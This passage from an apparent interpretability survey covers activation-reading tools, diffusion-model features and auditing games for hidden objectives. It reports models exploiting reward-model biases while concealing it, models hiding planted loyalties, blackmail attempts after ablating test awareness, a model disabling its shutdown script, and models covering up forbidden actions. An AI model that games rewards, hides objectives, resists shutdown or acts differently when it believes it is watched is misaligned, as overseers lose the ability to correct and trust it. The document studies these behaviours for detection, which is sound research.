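variance explained = 1 − loss / loss from always guessing the average activation

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 70 percent of the variance. The Claude NLAs typically explained 30 to 40 percent after training on the summaries and 60 to 80 percent after the full training. Each NLA reads a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and writes up to 500 tokens for each activation. Running it on every token of a long transcript would therefore take too much compute.

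### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

The researchers returned to the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. At the newline after "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. They edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a direction for steering:

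h_new = h + α|h| · (R(edited) − R(original)) / |R(edited) − R(original)|

Adding it at the newline worked about half the time. In one successful case, Opus wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were partly incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA at the layer where researchers had earlier found the plan.

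The direction might only promote the word "mouse", since that word appears in the edited text. Another experiment avoids this problem. Its prompt asked for a random odd number, but a system message said that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Opus with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random direction. The behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

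They interpret this result as evidence that the NLA captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, in which the steering direction carries the content of the edit and Opus responds as it would to a prompt with the same content. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not that it represents a belief.

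### Russian replies to English questions

The NLA's most useful finding concerned an error in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. On a prompt that mentioned vodka, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They examined five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply switched to it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

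This suggested that the model had learned to look for a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Anyone with access to the data can check these examples, so the finding does not depend on any one description being accurate.

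In another case, a faulty calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had already worked out the answer and used that instead. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the calculator returned anything.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

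A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested, but it may represent this without mentioning it. In one test, Opus 4.6 has the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In a transcript where it declined without mentioning a test, an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

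Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cannot observe whether the model has this suspicion, so they tested whether their measure changed when it should. For each transcript, they sampled 50 tokens from the response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to testing in the description of any of them. On real coding sessions, 2 of 50 transcripts met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.

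They then rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like ordinary requests. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical from its spectrum became a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance. Steering the model towards or away from representations of being tested also moved the measured rate in the expected direction.

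The rates are useful only for comparison. A rate of 20 percent does not mean the model assigns a 20 percent probability to being tested. Flagging a transcript when just one of its 50 descriptions is positive also magnifies rare errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently, it would flag about 5 percent of transcripts. On the blackmail test, the method missed some suspicion that the model had stated openly, because few of the sampled tokens came from that passage.

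These checks also cannot distinguish a suspicion of being tested from the cues that cause it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that an activation representing only artificial wording or a benchmark's format would pass all of them. There is good evidence that Opus represents something that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that this is a belief about being tested.

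The Jacobian lens gives more direct evidence that such representations affect behaviour. In a similar blackmail test, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's activations early in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda suggests that part of the effect may come from stopping the model from writing these words, since what it writes affects what it does next. In most of the altered runs, Sonnet still refused to blackmail on ethical grounds.

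### False details, accurate themes

NLA descriptions often contain statements that anyone can disprove by reading the prompt. For example, for a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. The researchers used a language model to check claims in the Opus NLA's descriptions of ordinary text. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject.

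The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and treat details that appear only once with suspicion. The finding is based on claims about the text, which they could check. Nobody knows whether it holds equally well for claims about what the model intends or believes.

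False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning, even though reconstruction had improved. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

### Whether good reconstruction makes a description true

The central argument of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* is that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does, just as a shelf number is enough to find a library book but doesn't describe its plot. When researchers traced how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced its representation of Texas with one of California. If the model had then failed to answer "Sacramento", that would have refuted their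 explanation. Reconstruction only compares the rebuilt activation with the original, so it doesn't test the individual sentences of the description.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how large this gap can be. He took a public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. The original descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 1,517 claims he changed, only about 2 percent lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing a description lowered the score little, but hiding its content words lowered it a great deal, so reconstruction depended mainly on the general subject.

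The 2 percent is a lower bound, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time in a control. Many of the details also seem to be missing from the activation, since a probe recovered specific facts much less accurately than general subjects. The verbalizer may therefore be adding plausible details of its own.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose contents he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the two parts developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstructor because both parts had learned to use it the same way. A reconstructor trained separately could not use most of this wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs, because paraphrasing, translating into French and reordering the paragraphs made reconstruction only slightly worse. Those changes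 would expose a code based on exact phrasing but could miss one based on false statements, which survive translation.

More training can improve reconstruction without making the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. All scores rose at first, but later the descriptions became less informative about the historical period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. A short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying that reward throughout training made them vague.

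### Asking an activation a question

Earlier methods also used language models to interpret activations. Patchscopes, from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, inserts an activation into a prompt that leads the model to describe it, without further training. LatentQA, from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, uses examples with known answers to train a model to answer questions about activations. For example, if an assistant is instructed to discuss paradoxes in quantum mechanics, the model learns to predict from the activations how the assistant will engage the user. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that first training them to reconstruct the text around an activation improves their performance.

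An oracle can address a specific question, whereas an NLA's output may not cover the topic a researcher cares about. But the question can suggest the answer. Someone who asks whether the model represents a user as Russian may get a plausible yes. Researchers investigating the language switches also wouldn't have known to ask that question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles on Opus 4.6 with LatentQA's data and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by 10 percent. Starting from an NLA produced better oracles than starting from Opus itself, but training to reproduce the preceding text often worked about as well and took less compute.

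That last result raises another objection, text inversion. A model that reads activations may mostly recover the text and then infer the rest from it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. NLAs trained on the original models named the word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. They could not have copied the word from the text, although a good guesser might have worked it out from the hints.

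Bazzani and Mossing, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared descriptions with the text itself. They asked Qwen3-8B for a book's period, an essay writer's native language and a blogger's age. It usually answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, so the NLA brought out information that the model could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other activation-based methods were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

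There is good evidence that the lens concepts researchers swapped in Claude are causally accurate, but weaker evidence for NLA descriptions, because only a few edits have been tested. The lens covers only single tokens and a small share of the variance. NLAs explain much more, but only at one layer, and explaining variance doesn't show that their claims are true. Neither method is clearly stable, because the two-step results did not fully carry over to Qwen and NLA details change from token to token. The ablations suggest that the lens directions are necessary for some multi-step tasks and unnecessary for many routine ones. The malformed training data case is direct evidence that the explanations can be useful to people, and NLAs also helped automated auditors in a benchmark described in a later section. However, the prompt-editing study found no benefit for predicting behaviour.

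## Visual concepts in the image generator SDXL Turbo

Researchers developed most of the methods in the earlier sections for language models, where they can measure an intervention's effect from the logits of a correct and an incorrect token. Images have no equivalent of a correct token, because many different pictures satisfy a prompt such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes". An edit that adds what the researcher wanted may also ruin the rest of the picture.

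Most image generators are now diffusion models, which start from random noise and run the same network several times, removing some of the noise at each step until a picture remains. Latent diffusion models do this on a small grid of vectors, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. In many of them the prompt enters through cross-attention, with queries from positions in the image and keys and values from the words of the prompt. A feature therefore has a position in the image and a denoising step as well as a layer. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) points out that classical feature visualisation, which searches for an input that activates a feature as strongly as possible, must be adapted to work on latent diffusion models.

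This research has a precedent in work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of generator that makes a picture in one pass. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for single units that correspond to objects. They compared the places where a unit was active with the places where a segmentation model found, say, a tree, as the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes. They then forced the matching units off and on to see whether trees disappeared or appeared. The method can find only objects that the segmentation model already recognises.

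### Features in four blocks of SDXL Turbo

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find visual concepts without being given a list of objects. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of the open model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that needs one to four denoising steps. The prompt enters its network through 11 transformer blocks. The researchers ablated each block and chose the four whose ablation had the most visible effect on the images. They trained one SAE per block on what the block adds to the residual stream at each position of a 16 × 16 grid, using 1.5 million prompts. Each of the best SAEs had 5,120 features, with at most 160 active at any position.

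To switch a feature on or off, they changed the block's update at row i and column j:

new updateᵢⱼ = updateᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ f

Here f is the feature's direction and Aᵢⱼ is its strength at position (i, j), so a researcher can add a feature to just part of a picture. The researchers used one feature to give a pirate's face the texture of a tiger.

To test whether a feature responds to one kind of thing, the researchers used CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and texts in a shared vector space. They took ten images that strongly activated the feature and averaged the CLIP similarity of every pair. Random images scored 0.57, and images generated from the same prompt scored 0.89.

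| Block | What its features seem to control | Similarity, SAE features | Similarity, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition: which things appear, their size and framing | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | Unclear; some features mark positions, such as the left part of a face | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | Local details, such as collars and buttons | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | Style: colour, texture and light | 0.73 | 0.66 |

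Other tests support these roles. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the composition features from images that activate them. The researchers then ran the model on an empty prompt with a single feature switched on. These images matched the feature's description almost as well (0.19) as the images that naturally activate it most (0.21), while random images scored 0.12. This is causal evidence from images that GPT-4o had not seen when it wrote the descriptions. When prompts resembled a feature's description, the feature was active in at least part of the image for 60 percent of images, compared with 6 percent for random prompts.

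Style features act more locally. Strongly suppressing one changed the colour of pixels in its active area by 125 on average, on a scale that runs to 765, and pixels elsewhere by only 27. For composition features the figures were 148 and 116. (The published table labels the two areas the other way round, which contradicts the paper's own text.)

### Scoring an edit

The researchers also built a benchmark, RIEBench, from 296 pairs of prompts covering nine kinds of edit. In one pair, the model draws a pig and a bunny from the same starting noise, and a segmentation model outlines each animal. The researchers rank features by

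score = share of total activity inside the pig − share of total activity inside the bunny

A feature with 6 percent of the activity in the pig and 1 percent in the bunny would score 0.05. While the model redraws the bunny, the researchers add the features with the highest scores and subtract those with the lowest. The CLIP similarity between the new image and the pig prompt should rise, while the LPIPS distance from the original bunny should stay small. LPIPS uses an image-recognition network to estimate how different two images look. An entirely new picture of a pig would have a high CLIP similarity to the prompt but also a large LPIPS distance from the bunny.

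At a given LPIPS distance, SAE features achieved higher CLIP similarity than neurons for every kind of edit except deleting an object, where the object sometimes moved to another part of the picture. A much simpler method, which copies the block's whole update inside the outline from one run to the other without a dictionary, was also highly effective. As the researchers transferred more SAE features at normal strength, the results approached those of the simpler method, so the SAE's advantage is finer control rather than a stronger effect.

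The benchmark selected mostly detail and style features. It selected few from the composition block, although that block had seemed powerful when the researchers painted with it by hand. The reason may be that the paired images share their noise and most of their prompt, so they differ little in composition.

Neural networks produced both scores, and features were compared with neurons and whole activations but not with random directions. The benchmark also treats the image from the changed prompt as the goal, so it cannot show that switching features works better than changing the prompt.

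*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about diffusion transformers, which use a transformer for denoising: interpreting a feature does not establish that it can control the picture. The paper's improved method of choosing features made the edited region match the target description more closely, but didn't consistently preserve the rest of the image. The researchers also picked the best steering strength separately for each case, so the gains look larger than a user could expect from a fixed setting.

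### Where styles and characters enter

Other researchers start from a known concept and look for the layers that matter for it. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) applied causal tracing, the method used to locate facts in GPT models, to objects, actions, colours and styles. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that tracing worked for early versions of Stable Diffusion but less well for the newer models SDXL and DeepFloyd. The 2024 paper's replacement method could trace some styles to a small set of neurons and edit those styles by switching the neurons off.

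For diffusion transformers, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how much each word contributes to the image at each block:

contribution of word j at position i = | Σ over heads of aᵢⱼ OV xⱼ |

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and OV xⱼ is what the head writes when it attends to the word. They averaged this quantity over positions, prompts and random seeds, and selected the blocks with the highest totals. To test the selection, they gave those blocks a neutral prompt and the other blocks the original. For example, the selected blocks received "a character walking through a desert" while the others received "the Batman walking through a desert".

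In the diffusion transformer PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four blocks removed the style of about 80 percent of the artists tested. Removing Picasso's style typically meant withholding his name from six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about twelve. In FLUX, another diffusion transformer, copyrighted characters, places and celebrities depended on fewer blocks than animals did. The experiments used automated measures to determine whether the concept was still visible.

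Zarei and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected blocks, either to teach the model a new subject or to remove an old one. They report that this taught new subjects better than fine-tuning every block and preserved unrelated images better too. As with successful edits to GPT models, this does not establish where the model stores the knowledge. The neutral-prompt test shows where the words "Van Gogh" enter the computation, but the weights that turn those words into brushstrokes may be elsewhere. Changing fewer weights could also protect unrelated images regardless of which blocks they are in. A fairer test of location would compare fine-tuning the selected blocks with fine-tuning an equal number of others. According to *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), which concerns video generators, work on erasing concepts with SAEs has mostly focused on which features to suppress, with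 the layer fixed in advance or picked by hand.

### Tracing features through FLUX.1 schnell

The best-documented recent study, *DifFRACT*, examines the connections between features as well as the features themselves. It adapts the attribution graphs used on Claude 3.5 Haiku to FLUX.1 schnell, which generates an image in four steps. In the first part of this model, text and image have separate residual streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of 16 blocks. They then tested hypotheses from the graphs by changing features during generation. In ten experiments, people compared 4,099 pairs of images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

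The graphs change greatly from step to step. For 20 image features, text sources supplied 90 percent of the influence at the first step and 5 percent at the last. If these figures are right, changing a text feature should work only in the early steps. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from 72 percent of images when done during the first two steps, and from none of 36 when done during the last two. An earlier SAE paper, *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), similarly found that composition settles in the first steps and style in the middle ones.

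The graphs also helped correct a common error. When asked for "a white stop sign", the model usually draws a red one. In the graph for a feature that represents red areas, the words "stop sign" increase the feature's activation more than "white" decreases it. The researchers suppressed this feature and three text features chosen using the graph. To test whether the graph was useful for choosing the text features, they compared it with simpler selection methods on eight prompts, with 30 seeds each.

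| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The experiment shows a benefit over its baseline, the ordinary prompt, which often fails. But the graph's lead over co-activation in producing the right colour is not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage is that it destroyed fewer objects, by 7.9 percentage points when one person labelled the images. When a vision-language model relabelled them, that gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant. The graph had larger leads on both measures on two other generators, FLUX.1 dev and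 Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, but only the vision-language model judged those images.

The choice of judge mattered even more in an experiment on baseball bats. Suppressing features for related words such as "glove" and "batter" was supposed to leave a plain wooden stick. Human annotators saw a plain stick in 87.5 percent of images and the judge model in 37.5 percent, mainly because it still labeled many of the sticks as bats. Both rates were lower when the researchers suppressed the features for the bat itself, which tended to replace or remove the object.

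The interventions are also extreme. In the colour test, the researchers multiplied each feature's activity by −80, although a transcoder's features are never negative in normal use. A control in another experiment makes it less likely that general damage explains the effects. In the graph of a feature for reflections, suppressing the main source often removed or weakened the reflection, while suppressing two low-ranked features from the same layer equally strongly left all 85 images unchanged. This control is closer to a random-direction test than anything in the SDXL Turbo benchmark, though it involved only two features.

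When prompted with "a room without a cat", SDXL Turbo usually draws a cat, even though a text feature for emptiness is active on "without". Amplifying that feature and its relatives raised the share of images with no cat only from 8.75 to 12.5 percent. The text stream appears to represent the absence, but the image stream hardly responds to it. On prompts for five objects, the model drew 5.3 on average, and amplifying the features for "five" raised this to 6.4, further from the requested number.

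Each graph explains only one feature at one position and step. For image features, the graph's named features account for about 46 percent of the input being explained, and error terms account for another 30 percent. Like the Haiku graphs, these graphs take attention patterns as given. They also leave out the model's last 41 blocks. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to look for testable ideas, so the published cases are not a random sample.

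### A circuit for "above" and "below"

Researchers have come closest to tracing a complete computation in much smaller models. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained diffusion transformers from scratch to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". One version represented each word with a fixed random vector, so the model itself had to compute the relation.

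Two cross-attention heads do most of this work. The first reads the relation word and marks where the first object should go. Its attention score at image position i is roughly

score = (Q pᵢ) · (K r)

where pᵢ encodes the position in the grid and r encodes the relation word. For "above", these scores form a smooth gradient that is highest at the top of the picture. The head is active from the first step, before there is any image to look at. A second head, in a later layer and mostly at later steps, connects each object's positions with the word for its shape.

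Removing the first head's attention to relation words cut layout accuracy from 67 to 33 percent. Removing the second head's attention to shape words cut shape accuracy from 90 to 76 percent. Other heads had little effect in either test. The smaller drop in shape accuracy suggests that shape information also reaches the image by other routes.

The circuit was different when the same kind of model used T5, a pretrained text encoder. T5 had already mixed the words' meanings together, and the image model read both the relation and the object from a single token. This version did equally well on ordinary prompts, but its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added one filler word. Large generators often use pretrained encoders, so some of their mistakes about left and right may start in the encoder, although nobody has yet traced this circuit in a large generator.

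Work on video is at an earlier stage. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) examines video generators that can solve visual puzzles such as finding a path. It finds that the solution develops over the denoising steps, rather than from frame to frame as earlier researchers had assumed. The model generates several possible paths at once in the early steps and narrows them to one in the late steps. The paper does not identify which parts of the model carry out this process.

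Evidence for causal accuracy is good for many individual visual features and weaker for the connections between them. Coverage is low because the SDXL Turbo study examined four of 11 blocks and each FLUX graph explains a single feature. Features learned from one-step generation also work over several steps and in the original SDXL, which suggests they are stable, but the spatial circuit changes with the text encoder. Suppressing the right features often removes an object, so those features are necessary for the object in those images. The emptiness features show that a correct representation in the text stream may not be sufficient to produce an object. The colour corrections are a practical use, but the researchers made them themselves. None of these studies measured whether the explanations help other people predict or repair a generator's mistakes.

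## Finding a hidden objective in a model trained to have one

When researchers corrected the colour of stop signs in FLUX, they already knew what was wrong with the pictures. A harder test of an explanation is whether someone can use it to discover something they did not know. Somebody else has to know the answer to score the test, so researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask other people, or AI agents, to find it. They call this investigation an audit.

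### The auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective that concerned its own training. Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate each answer. An assistant can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and would then pursue a high score instead of the user's interests, even when its answers looked helpful.

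Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe two stages of training. The first used synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. In the second, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

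Marks and colleagues used the remaining five as a check. The model acted on these too, although it had encountered them only in the documents. This suggests it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models favour, not just to follow 47 separate habits.

Four teams then had up to three days to investigate, without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective, and searches of the training data. Four results are too few to separate the contributions of these methods. They show the value of access more clearly than the value of interpretability, because the training data contained the documents that revealed the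 objective.

An auditor who searches text has to think of the right term. An SAE can help by listing concepts that are active in the model, and a suspicious feature leads to the documents that activate it. But this benefit may depend on the SAE's training data. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own data but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented study. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents.

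### Repeating the game with agents

Because agents can play the game many times, researchers can measure how often they succeed. Bricken and colleagues' agent found the objective in 13 percent of single investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which put activations into words. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. It could question the model, and in different runs it also had an NLA, an SAE, a search tool for the training data, or some combination of these. Both the NLA and the SAE were trained on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. To win, the auditor had to do more than list odd habits; it had to establish that the model had learned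 of its biases as a documented fact about reward models.

Agents with an NLA could win without any access to the training data, a result Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it contained chocolate and ran the NLA over the response. The resulting descriptions included references to the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE did not reliably help in any configuration. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, which the agent could already see, but none for reward-model bias.

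When agents could also search the training data, an NLA raised the success rate of those with the complete data but did not help those with only the first-stage data. Agents with only the first-stage data usually searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. They did better than agents with all the data, which assumed that the fault came from the second stage and mostly looked there. NLAs helped agents connect a bias to its cause but did not significantly increase the number of biases they found.

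Two choices in the set-up favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through named particular biases but did not mention reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules because the earlier version gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. Evidence from SAEs qualified for the same credit but still made no difference.

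### Fifty-six models with secrets

A single model with one hidden objective is a narrow basis for judging tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They made four models for each behaviour, training two on 3,000 example conversations and two on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess. One method rewarded evasive answers, and a stricter method, KTO, also penalised confessions.

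The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, on many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, on many generated prompts | 53.2% |
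| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, on many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Their success depended on a helper model that wrote varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary conversation.

The tools that use activations had more mixed results. On models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, were among the best of the five. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

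A tool may score low because of the agent using it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help agents in an investigation. The agents used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better auditor might have done more with the same tool output.

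The benchmark also differs from the hidden-objective game in the problem it sets. Many of its behaviours show up in ordinary answers, so the agent can often identify them through conversation alone. The agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs without any extra tool. The game's biases are also visible, but the agent has to explain them. The two studies suggest that internal tools are more useful for finding the cause of a behaviour than for noticing it, although the evidence about causes comes from a single model.

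Auditors with access to an earlier version of a model can also compare the two versions. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning, to find those behind a newly trained behaviour. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing a model only by asking it questions could miss this difference.

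### Planted and natural objectives

The AuditBench results suggest that a planted objective can be unusually easy to find. Models trained on documents disclosed their planted behaviour more readily and were easier to audit than those trained on conversations. With generated prompts, text completion uncovered the behaviour in more than 80 percent of investigations of the document-trained models, while its gains on the conversation-trained models largely disappeared after the stricter training. The model in the auditing game was also trained on documents that explicitly stated its hidden objective. An objective that emerged by accident might not be described anywhere in the training data, and the model might be unable to describe it.

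Planted objectives are harder to find in one respect, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to conceal them. NLAs have also helped to explain at least one natural fault, Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, but that fault was obvious to anyone who read the replies. Success in an auditing game does not show that a tool would reveal an objective nobody suspected.

It also does not show that the tool describes the mechanism correctly. The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. It might have decoded chocolate from an activation and filled in the rest using that knowledge. The NLAs from the later layer are some evidence against this, because they described individual biases without making the same connection. Either way, the agent learned something true about the model, since the knowledge had to come from the model's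 training. Supporting the stronger claim, that the model was representing reward-model bias while it wrote the recipe, requires intervening on that representation.

### The turn to practical tasks

Some researchers now consider tests of this kind a better guide than the pursuit of a complete explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Progress in this work, including their own, had disappointed them. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, without knowing how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. They learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks, even though many of the results were negative.

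They now begin with a goal that matters for safety and choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should reflect progress towards that goal. One of their examples, the auditing game, shows that a proxy task can be about understanding. Another concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but which had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did not improve on this simple method.

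The team also recommends trying the easiest methods first, even if they ignore the model's internals. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to explain its activations.

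Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction, for partly different reasons. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

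One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gemini investigation succeeded because the model's confusion was visible in its written reasoning. If such evidence becomes less common, researchers will need internal methods for questions they can now settle by reading. Lindsey also points out that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

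### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that someone who understands a mechanism can debug a failure instead of guessing at its cause, and that researchers were already finding simpler and more faithful circuits. The work described earlier on decomposing a model's weights and reading its neurons also continues to pursue the larger aim.

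A commenter on the DeepMind essay objected to choosing research by its expected impact. The commenter argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that nobody can predict their uses, just as Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world. Another commenter answered that the great majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to pursue it. But they think too many researchers already prefer such work, and they advise working on an idea for a set time, often about two weeks, and then checking whether it is leading anywhere.

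Proxy tasks can also mislead. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a sympathetic review, warns of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team recommends continuing to check the task against the original goal.

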